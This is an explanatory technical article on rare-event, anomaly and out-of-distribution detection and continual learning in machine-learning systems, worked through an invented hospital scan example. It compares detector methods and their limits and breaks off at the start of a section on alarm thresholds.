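# Detecting and learning from rare events in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

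## Why a fixed model misses rare events, and what continued learning can change

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect data, adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the output is right often enough, and release the model. In a static model, the parameters then stay fixed while the inputs keep changing. A hospital buys a new scanner, or fraudsters invent a new trick, and the model has to respond to cases that were rare or absent in its training data. Several research fields address this problem, including anomaly detection, out-of-distribution detection and lifelong learning, but they developed largely separately.

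In an invented example used throughout, a hospital service reads 1,000,000 scans a year with the help of a fixed model. One dangerous finding appears in 1 of every 10,000 scans, or about 100 times a year.

### Rare, new, changed or corrupted

A rare event is one that seldom appears in a system's inputs, whether or not the model has seen it before. An edge case is a rare or extreme situation within a system's intended use that the system may handle badly. An anomaly is an input that departs from what someone has defined as normal. Yang, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog detector" in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), for which steaks, rice and cats are all anomalies. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as an object of a class that wasn't in that data.

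These terms overlap but mean different things. The dangerous finding is rare, but it is in-distribution if the training archive contains examples of it. Scans from a newly installed machine may be out-of-distribution even if hundreds arrive every day. Researchers therefore distinguish semantic shift, in which new categories appear, from covariate shift, in which the same categories look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with one that encounters familiar objects at night.

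For the hospital, four cases matter, and each calls for a different response.

| Case | In the hospital | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but known | The dangerous finding, with some labelled examples in the archive | Collect more examples, or give more weight to the existing ones |
| New in kind | A disease or implant absent from the training data | Pass the scan to a human reader now; label it and train on it later |
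| Known but changed by drift | A familiar finding that looks different on a new scanner | Retrain or recalibrate on recent scans |
| Corrupted data | A truncated file, or a scan filed under the wrong body part | Repair or remove it, and keep it out of training |

A team that mistakes corrupted files for a new disease will train on bad data, and a team that mistakes a new disease for a corrupted file may delete its only example. An alarm alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because all but the rare-but-known case can look unusual to a detector. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this point for systems that keep learning, where even shifts of the same type may require different responses: cleaning the input, discarding it or retraining. Some drift can't be detected by inspecting the inputs at all. If clinicians revise their criteria for the dangerous finding,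 the scans look the same but the correct answers change.

### Why average loss neglects rare cases

Training minimises a loss, a measure of error, averaged over all the examples. If π is the base rate of the dangerous finding, the average splits into two parts:

average error = (1 − π) × error on ordinary scans + π × error on dangerous scans

In the hospital π is 0.0001, so errors on dangerous scans carry one ten-thousandth of the weight. A model that labels every scan "no finding" is wrong on 100 scans a year and right on 999,900, which makes it 99.99% accurate. A model that catches 90 of the 100 dangerous findings and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of ordinary scans, about 500 a year, makes about 510 errors. Its accuracy is lower, at 99.95%, even though the first model is useless for finding dangerous scans. The same happens with real data. Corizzo and Faber (2025), in a tutorial on anomaly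 detection, cite a set of 284,807 card transactions of which 492 were fraudulent. A model that approved every transaction would be right 99.83% of the time.

Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) when the model gave probability p to the correct answer. This helps a little, because it penalizes confident misses more than a count of errors would. But if a dangerous finding appears in 1 of every 10,000 scans, a model that assigns every scan that probability has an average cross-entropy of about 0.001 on that question, so even perfect detection could lower the average by no more than that. If the model also grades a dozen common findings, it can gain as much by slightly improving its predictions on those. The model also sees few examples to learn from, since only about one in 40 random batches of 256 scans contains a dangerous finding.

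All of this follows from the objective, which engineers can change before release, and not from the model being fixed afterward. If a missed finding counts for more than about 5.6 false alarms, the model with 510 errors is better than the one with 100. But weighting is limited by the examples available. A hundred examples counted many times still come from a hundred scans, and weighting can't help with a kind of finding that has no examples.

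### Confidence about the unfamiliar

One might hope that a model would at least be unsure when it meets something new. Often it is not, and part of the reason lies in how a classifier produces its probabilities. It computes a score f for each class it knows and converts the scores with the softmax function, so that the probability of class k is

p(k) = e^f(k) / (sum of e^f over all known classes)

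The model's probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between the class scores. If a scan of an unknown disease scores somewhat higher on one familiar class than on the others, the model will label it as that class.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem gets worse with distance from the training data in ReLU networks, a very common type. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Scaling up an input moves it outwards in a straight line, and beyond some point that line stays in a single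 region. There the scores change in proportion to the distance travelled, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches one. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Ten times as far out, the gap is about 20, and the confidence is within about two billionths of 100%.

The proof assumes an unbounded space, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. It explains why a classifier may tend to be overconfident on the hospital's scans, but does not guarantee that it will be. They also show that not all classifiers become overconfident far from their training data, since the probabilities from a radial basis function network approach equal values for all classes there.

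For images, the evidence is observational. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, describe confident but incorrect predictions as common when inputs differ from the training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements from about a decade of papers that softmax can reflect ambiguity among the known classes but not gaps in what the model has learned. For example, a scan halfway between two familiar diseases may well get 50% for each, but a scan unlike either can still get 99% for one of them.

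Even on familiar inputs, confidence scores cluster near 100%. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper about protecting classifiers from being copied, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. That figure covers only familiar images, so it doesn't measure behaviour on unfamiliar ones. But it suggests that 99% could be an unusually low score for such a classifier, and a clinician who took the number at face value would have no way of knowing this.

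Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, and confidence also fell on photographs from unrelated collections. But the engineer has to choose which training examples stand in for unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) argues that existing methods choose them by rules of thumb and do not deliberately target the ambiguous regions where overconfidence is most likely.

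### How much has the model never seen?

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to his wartime work with Alan Turing, puts a number on the unseen. It gives the chance that the next input will be of a kind that has not appeared so far:

chance of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (inputs seen)

If each scan is removed from the archive in turn, its kind is missing from the rest only when that scan was the sole example. Such a scan would have been new to an archive made up of all the others, so the share of these scans in the archive estimates the share of future scans whose kind is not yet in it.

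Suppose the hospital has sorted its 1,000,000 scans into kinds and finds 50 kinds that occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scan is of a kind absent from the archive is 50 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. That implies about 50 such scans in the next million.

The fifty scans may contain fewer than fifty new kinds, because a new kind can appear more than once. The Good–Toulmin formula estimates the number of new kinds. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) presents it alongside Good–Turing. For a second sample as large as the first, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. If the hospital has seen 50 kinds once, 20 twice and 10 three times, and the later terms roughly cancel, it should expect about 40 new kinds. The estimate can become unstable when the second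 sample is larger than the first.

The systematic error in the hospital's figure of 50 is small, at most about two scans in a million by the bound in Lee and Böhme's *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024). Random error is harder to estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error at roughly 0.61 divided by the number of inputs. For a million scans, that allows a typical error of about 780 scans per million, many times the estimate itself, so a guarantee that covers every conceivable distribution is of no practical use to the hospital. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains why nobody should expect a better one, since no estimator of the unseen share is reliably consistent without some assumption about the distribution. If the number of kinds seen once behaves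 like an ordinary random count, the 50 would vary by about seven either way from chance alone, so "some tens of scans" is a fair reading.

The estimate is less reliable with small samples. Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example in which 15 answers from a language model fall into six meanings, three of which occur once. The estimate is 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% built into the example. If one more meaning had occurred once among the 15 answers, the estimate would have been 27%.

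In practice, two conditions matter more than the error bounds. First, the estimate depends on how kinds are defined, and a radiologist who sorts more finely will find more kinds that occur only once. Second, as Lee and Böhme state, the estimate assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution, an assumption that a new scanner or an epidemic breaks. Good–Turing therefore estimates how much remains unseen in a stable stream, but it does not detect drift.

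### Learning after release, and its price

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, aims to let a model keep learning from a sequence of data and tasks while retaining what it learned before. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on it called Lifelong Learning Machines, or L2M. *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (DARPA, 2017) announced the goal of building systems that learn from new situations and become more reliable, within limits that they cannot override. In that announcement, programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that taking a system out of service to retrain it was "just not scalable". DARPA announced its choice of research teams in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). Slides from DARPA (2018) list five capabilities for an L2M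 system: learning during operation, adapting to new tasks, selecting its inputs to suit its goal, balancing stability against change, and safety monitoring. The programme has since ended, according to DARPA's *L2M* page.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Corizzo and Faber attribute it mostly to gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Each step changes the parameters to lower the loss on the current examples. The same parameters also support older abilities, and nothing in the calculation protects those abilities if no older examples are present. *Lifelong learning machines (L2M)* (Pilly, 2019) reports results from the programme's team at HRL Laboratories. Over a sequence of tasks, the loss rose by 134% when the team trained on new material alone, and by less than 2% when it also replayed old material.

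The more readily a model changes, the faster it learns and the faster it forgets. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off across five L2M systems, all in simulated worlds. A team led by the University of Pennsylvania compared two ways of classifying household objects. One learned faster, scoring 3.40 on speed of learning relative to a model trained on a single task, against 1.61 for the other. It also forgot more on average, scoring −20.8 on retention of earlier tasks, where zero means no change, against −0.4 for the slower learner. Its retention scores varied widely between runs.

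However, stronger protection of old knowledge does not always improve retention at the expense of new learning. In a driving simulator, the HRL team cut the strength of one protection mechanism to a tenth of its usual value. Average retention improved from −2.73 to 0.26, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while learning efficiency fell by about half. The team had expected strong protection to do harm in this setting because it also preserves badly learned versions of a task, which then interfere with later learning. This could be a problem for rare events, because a model that has seen only three examples of a finding has probably learned it badly.

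L2M's tests also differ from the hospital's problem in how experiences are grouped. Baker and colleagues define lifelong learning as a sequence of tasks in which experiences of the same task arrive in blocks. In the hospital, about ten thousand ordinary scans separate one dangerous finding from the next.

### Self-updating models and central retraining

Continued learning can mean two different things. A model can update its own parameters in use as data come in, which is what DARPA wanted. Or the developers can gather cases from the field, train a new version away from patients, test it and release it. That version then stays fixed until the next release. Central retraining is slower, but the hospital knows which version it is running and what tests that version passed.

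A model that keeps updating itself is much harder to test than a fixed one. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) favour lifelong learning but acknowledge that it requires extra computation and memory, learning and prediction at the same time on local hardware, and evaluation during deployment, whereas developers ordinarily test a model before release. Two hospitals that began with identical copies could have different models within weeks, so a test of one would not cover the other.

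High-stakes systems appear to rely mainly on central retraining. Faber, Corizzo and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection*, describe models trained offline as the common choice for detecting lesions in medical images, and give crowd monitoring and real-time fatigue detection as uses where models adapt as they run. Soltoggio and colleagues likewise describe training a model and then freezing it for deployment as the established pattern, and systems that always learn as a goal. DARPA (2019) described taking a system offline and retraining it as the only way to add new information with the technology of the time. These are researchers' descriptions of their field, not counts of products in service, and they are stronger evidence of reliance on central retraining in medical imaging than in driving or fraud control.

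### Do static systems ignore rare events?

DARPA's 2018 slides contrast a fielded machine that keeps repeating its mistakes with one that improves over time. The contrast is fair for fixed parameters, since a static model that misreads a scan today will misread an identical scan next year, but it goes too far for whole systems. Engineers can weight the dangerous finding heavily before release, or add a detector that passes unusual inputs to a person, as Yang and colleagues suggest for a car that meets a scene absent from its training. Kazanskii and Kasianov's method checks how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of a new image in the model's internal representation, and filters out predictions where coverage is thin. This filtering raised accuracy on the remaining images without the model learning anything new.

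Continued learning can also make a model worse at detecting rare cases. If the hospital's model updated itself every week on that week's scans alone, it would learn from about 19,000 scans and, on average, two dangerous findings. Roughly one week in seven would have none. Each update would shift the model towards ordinary scans, with few or no dangerous findings to counteract the shift. Faber and colleagues observe that updating gradually erodes past knowledge. This is useful in crowd monitoring, where only the people present now matter, but harmful where old conditions return. Corizzo and Faber report that anomaly detectors updated without any safeguard did worse than a set of separate models, one for each condition, and that replaying stored examples helped.

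How much continued learning can help also depends on how often rare events repeat. Of the estimated 50 scans next year from about 40 unseen kinds, about 40 will be first appearances, with no earlier example to learn from. Even a model that mastered each kind from a single labelled scan could improve only on the other 10. The benefit grows over later years. If the stream stays stable, about 50 scans every year will be of kinds the static model has not learned, while that number would keep falling for a model that learned and retained each kind. The benefit comes sooner for the dangerous finding, because 100 new cases a year are available to label. A detector has to catch the 40 first appearances unless a person happens to notice them.

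## Choosing a detector for unusual inputs

A detector computes an anomaly score for each scan and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors need only the existing classifier's output, while others need stored training data, a second model or a collection of example outliers. Detectors also differ in which unusual scans they miss.

### How researchers measure detectors

Most comparisons report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare unusual inputs are, but a hospital can't work out from it how many alarms to expect.

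Another common measure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. The researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of unusual inputs raise an alarm, then measures the share of normal inputs that also raise one. Many papers use the name FPR@95 for the reverse, the share of unusual inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this second version, as do the FPR@95 figures below. Lower is better for both measures, but their values are not interchangeable. Letting 95% of normal scans pass would mean about 50,000 false alarms a year in the hospital, so a real service would need to let a larger share pass than the benchmarks do.

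### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier gives to its top class:

anomaly score = 1 − max p(k)

A detector based on the model's softmax confidence requires no new data or retraining, so the hospital could add it to its existing model in an afternoon. It typically fails when softmax is overconfident, which can let a scan of an unknown disease pass as normal.

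The energy score also requires only the classifier, but it uses the class scores f before softmax converts them:

energy = −T × ln(sum over all classes of e^(f(k)/T))

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Energy is low when at least one class score is high, and it rises when all of them are low. Softmax discards this information. If every class score drops by 5, the probabilities stay the same, but the energy goes up by 5.

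One score can therefore flag a scan that the other does not. Suppose the hospital's model sorts scans into three classes, and engineers have set one alarm for a top probability below 90% and another for an energy above −7.

| Scan | Class scores | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar disease, on the border between two classes | 10, 10, 0 | 50% (alarm) | −10.7 (pass) |
| B: implant absent from the training data | 4, 0, 0 | 96% (pass) | −4.0 (alarm) |

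Energy works better on both scans here, but only because the implant produced low scores for every class. Neither test would flag an implant that resembled a known finding and scored 12, 0, 0. Energy can also fail on inputs far from the training data, where the highest class score in a ReLU network may keep growing with distance.

Results on hard tests are poor. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The average FPR@95 was above 60% for maximum softmax probability, energy and two related scores. If the hospital's detector performed like this, each year it would catch at most 20 of the roughly 50 scans of kinds absent from the archive, and it would raise 50,000 false alarms.

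Li and colleagues found even higher rates for text. They gave sentence pairs from two other datasets to a language model that had classified the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy. The FPR@95 was above 95% for SNLI and above 92% for QNLI. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels. The model may classify those pairs correctly, in which case letting them through does little harm.

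### Scores from distance to the training data

Before a network computes class scores, it converts each image into a long list of numbers called features. A distance-based detector compares the features of a new scan with those of the training scans. The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its average:

distance = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the feature list of the new scan, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ measures deviations relative to this normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the distance when that feature's standard deviation is 1, and 1 when it is 3. Engineers need a labelled training set to compute the averages and the covariance.

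Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It averages the distances from the new scan to its k closest training scans:

distance = (1/k) × sum over the k nearest scans of ‖h − h_i‖

This doesn't require labels, but the hospital must store the features of its training scans and search them for every new one. Both detectors also depend on features that shift whenever the model is retrained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) found that Mahalanobis distance did much worse than simple output scores on models that kept learning.

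Distance scores typically fail when the classifier hasn't learned the features that distinguish an unusual input from the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to separate the two. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A hospital model trained to separate fractures from pneumonia could likewise place an unfamiliar tumour in the middle of one of its known classes.

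Even when the features contain the difference, the detector may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues used both normal and unusual images to select the most useful directions in the feature space, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one collection of unusual images made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the next unusual scan will look like can't make this selection in advance.

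The engineer would also have to compare detectors on the hospital's own model, because the winner of a published comparison may not be the best choice for it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 models and four categories of unusual images. The pairing of model and detector alone accounted for over 20% of the variance in performance. More accurate classifiers did not consistently make better detectors.

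### Reconstruction error and density models

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train one on normal scans and use the rebuilding error as the anomaly score:

score = ‖scan − rebuilt scan‖²

An autoencoder can be trained on a collection of mostly normal scans without diagnoses. It is meant to learn to rebuild only images that resemble its training data. A broken file or a scan of the wrong body part may produce a large error, but a small lesion often will not. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.04% of a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so small errors along the edges of every rib can add up to more than the error from the lesion. An autoencoder that has become good at rebuilding images in general may also rebuild the lesion well.

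Density models are a more principled approach. They learn a probability density p(x) over normal images, and the detector raises an alarm when −ln p(x) is high. They also need only normal data. However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this approach can fail. They trained three types of density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and other common things. All three gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they had learned from. The same reversal appeared with several other pairs of collections, such as when models were trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers.

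This is possible because a region can have high density and still contain very few inputs. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 32 units from it. An input exactly at the centre would get a better score than nearly any real sample, even though it resembles none of them.

Li and colleagues give a second reason, which applies even in one dimension. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x comes from the unusual distribution depends on a ratio:

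p(x | unusual) / p(x | normal)

The ideal score for detecting unusual inputs is the ratio of their probability density to that of normal inputs, and a density model of normal data estimates only the denominator. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags inputs far below 0, where unusual ones hardly ever occur. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives 0.92, because its anomaly score rises with the input's value.

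Evidence suggests that making density models fit better won't be enough to improve detection. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) retested likelihood with newer models, on pairs of image collections that it describes as trivially separable. It judged each model by how well likelihood separated the two collections rather than by how high the likelihood was, which is the right criterion for a detector. But in later work by Li and colleagues, detection steadily improved as they deliberately worsened a density model of ImageNet features.

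### Training with example outliers

The detectors so far learn only from normal data. Outlier exposure adds a collection of unusual examples and trains the classifier to be unsure about them:

loss = error on normal examples + α × (difference from equal class probabilities on outliers)

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. Hein and colleagues did the same with noise images, and outlier exposure extends the idea to real photographs. Engineers can instead add an extra class for "anything else", or fine-tune the model to give outliers a higher energy than normal inputs.

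These methods work best when the example outliers resemble those the system meets later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "anything else" class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In the hospital, examples of known implants would probably help the system detect a new implant more than a new disease.

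Outlier exposure can also harm the classifier. In a test by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A hospital that installs a new scanner wants its model to read the new scans correctly, and training the model to be uncertain about unusual inputs could make those readings less accurate.

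*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) reports a better outcome on photographs of plant diseases. Energy-based fine-tuning was the best of six methods at detecting unusual images. It needed no labelled outliers or knowledge of the test distribution, and classification accuracy on familiar images remained stable. Li and colleagues had found a loss of accuracy on familiar images too, so the loss seems to depend on the method and the data. Stable accuracy on familiar photographs doesn't show how well a model will classify photographs from a new camera.

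### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

Researchers call an input a semantic anomaly when the objects in it are familiar but their combination or context is not. For example, a driving system has seen trucks and traffic lights many times, but it may wrongly stop for traffic lights that a truck is carrying to a building site. In a hospital, an example would be a healthy heart on the right side of the chest.

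Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built an early detector for such cases. In its text version, a vision model lists the objects in a scene, and a language model converts the list into an embedding, a set of numbers arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. The detector then compares the new embedding e with the stored embeddings of ordinary scenes:

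score = −max over stored scenes i of (e · e_i) / (‖e‖ ‖e_i‖)

Sinha and colleagues also use nearest-neighbour distance, but they apply it to a description of the scene instead of the classifier's features. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes would pass when each was compared with all the others. If a scene exceeds the threshold, a larger language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous. Using the larger model only for flagged scenes saves time, because one small embedding model took about 0.03 seconds per scene, while GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason through one.

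They tested several versions in a driving simulator, with anomalies based on documented failures such as a stop sign printed on a billboard.

| Detector | Anomalies detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings from Mistral, a language model | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, a vision-language model, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| Image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions | 86% | 5% |
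| Mahalanobis distance on the vehicle's object detector | 40% | 13% |
| CLIP, with stored scenes only from routes without anomalies | 99% | 57% |

The result in the top row is optimistic because the text came from the simulator's own correct list of objects rather than from a vision model, which could make mistakes. The bottom row matters more for deployment. In the other CLIP test, the stored scenes included ordinary views of the same routes where the anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from storage, CLIP flagged more than half of the ordinary scenes, because its embeddings mix appearance with meaning and the new scenery looked different. A hospital that used image embeddings could get a similar number of false alarms after switching to a new scanner.

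The larger language model had to separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. In a text simulation of an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a safety response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without that reasoning, it did so for only 65% of the dangerous ones.

These models are now old, and later work has moved towards vision-language models, which take images and text together. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several language models on real driving edge cases and found that they could potentially complement the driving system, though its evidence is qualitative. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes simple prompting as unreliable and often dependent on costly proprietary models. It instead structures the model's reasoning, has people check the resulting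 labels, and uses them to fine-tune a small model that can classify a scene in one step.

Speed remains a constraint in a vehicle. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) proposed running a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters alongside the driving system. They tested the model on static and video inputs before any deployment. Storing its parameters with fewer bits and optimising its computations cut the time per check to about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than before. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. But with a different compression format, recall (the share of anomalies detected) fell to 10.6%. Engineers therefore have to test the compressed model that will run in the car, since results from the full model may not carry over.

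An unusual scene doesn't always require unusual behaviour, and a car can behave wrongly in an ordinary-looking one. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore monitored what the car did. A vision-language model was given a stretch of video with the outcome hidden and predicted the action the scene required. The monitor then compared this prediction with the car's actual path. They tested it on 235 generated clips, of which the published rates imply that 110 showed anomalous behaviour and 125 did not.

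The two-step monitor caught 85 of the 110 anomalies, compared with 59 for a model that judged the video in one step. It also raised more false alarms, 15 against 9. Overall accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.0%, but nearly half of the clips were anomalous, a far higher share than on real roads. In ordinary driving, false alarms on 12% of normal clips would be far too many for a system that stops the car at every alarm.

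### What a detector cannot know

A detector trained only on normal data relies on assumptions about what unusual data will look like. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when such a detector can be guaranteed to succeed. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every pair of normal and unusual distributions under consideration.

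A small example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose half of the hospital's ordinary scans are of type A and half are of type B. In one future, all scans from unusual sources look like type A, and in another, they all look like type B. A detector that ranks A as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first future and 0.25 in the second. Ranking B as more suspicious reverses the two figures. The training data are identical in both futures, so no algorithm can use them to determine which ranking is better, and more ordinary scans won't help.

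The normal and unusual scans overlap in this example. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable when such overlap is allowed and the distributions are otherwise unrestricted. The extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that even without overlap, detection with fully connected networks, a common basic type, is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital scans meet that condition, but there are so many possible scans that the guarantee has little practical value.

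They also show that detection is learnable under some realistic restrictions, such as when unusual images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that the theory had been too pessimistic about practice. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed could depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and unusual inputs was not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection became learnable if a known minimum gap separated the two. The algorithm for this case, nearest-neighbour distance with a fixed threshold, accepts an input if it lies within that gap of a training example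 and rejects everything else. It accepts no unusual inputs, and false alarms become rare as the training examples fill in the normal region.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. That is plausible for a scan of the wrong body part, but a new disease that closely resembles pneumonia may leave no useful gap between new and familiar scans.

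Li and colleagues argue that the standard detectors measure the wrong quantity, even where normal and unusual images are easy to tell apart. Output scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and distance scores measure whether features are atypical, but neither measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution. In ImageNet, for example, many photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure which label to give. These photographs are normal by definition, but output scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

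Several common improvements don't solve this problem. One is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar input, but with more normal data the models converge and disagree less on unfamiliar inputs too. Combining output and distance scores helped on some datasets but not others. Larger models with broader training did better, but the gains came slowly. To estimate how much improvement was possible, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unusual images. Even with features from the largest model they tested, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. They call that error irreducible, but it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features.

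Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies in part that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In one benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as the unusual class, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them to learn what was normal. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911. This failure could be fixed, unlike the ones that Li and colleagues describe.

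The rest of Balachandran's results support their argument. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples of both normal and unusual inputs separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on normal data matched it. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but its results agree with those of Li and colleagues on different data. The features often contain the information needed to recognise an unusual input, but a detector trained only on normal data lacks the examples needed to learn which information to use.

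The argument is strongest against a classifier trained on a few classes and then expected to detect anything outside them. An imperfect detector can still be useful, because a score that ranks some new diseases near the top gives a radiologist a better place to start than a random sample. But the absence of alarms is weak evidence that nothing new has arrived.

### Matching detectors to rare events

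Because the archive contains labelled examples of the hospital's dangerous finding, the model can have a class for it. When the model recognises the finding, the top probability is high, the energy is low and the features lie near the class average, so a detector using any of these scores treats the scan as normal. This happened in Balachandran's faulty benchmark, where the detector rated memos as more normal than other documents from known classes, while a classifier trained with labels separated them perfectly. Memos were not rare in that archive, and a finding with few training examples might still look unusual, but the hospital can't rely on that. It needs a classifier trained specifically on the finding.

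No single detector covers the other cases either. The table gives a reasonable first choice for each, to be tested on the hospital's own model and scans.

| Kind of rare event | First choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rare case of a known class, such as the dangerous finding | Classifier trained on labelled cases, with extra weight and its own alarm threshold | Misses forms of the finding unlike the labelled cases; anomaly scores often pass the finding as normal |
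| New kind, very different from the archive, such as an unknown type of implant | Energy score, or nearest-neighbour distance using a broadly trained model | Misses new kinds that happen to share features with a known class |
| New kind, similar to a known class, such as a disease resembling pneumonia | Training with similar outliers if they exist, plus human review of a random sample | Outliers of the wrong type help little; a random sample finds few rare cases |
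| Familiar parts in an unusual combination, such as a heart on the right side | Vision-language model, or comparison of scene descriptions with past ones | Slow or costly; image embeddings may flag harmless changes in appearance |
| Known finding changed by drift, such as scans from a new machine | Distance scores compared across groups of recent scans | Cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the scans look the same |
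| Corrupted data, such as a truncated file | File checks, then reconstruction error | Misses intact scans with the wrong patient or label |

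## Setting alarm thresholds when true cases are rare

Every detector needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. When true cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them a hundred to one, even if the detector does well in tests.

### How many alarms are true

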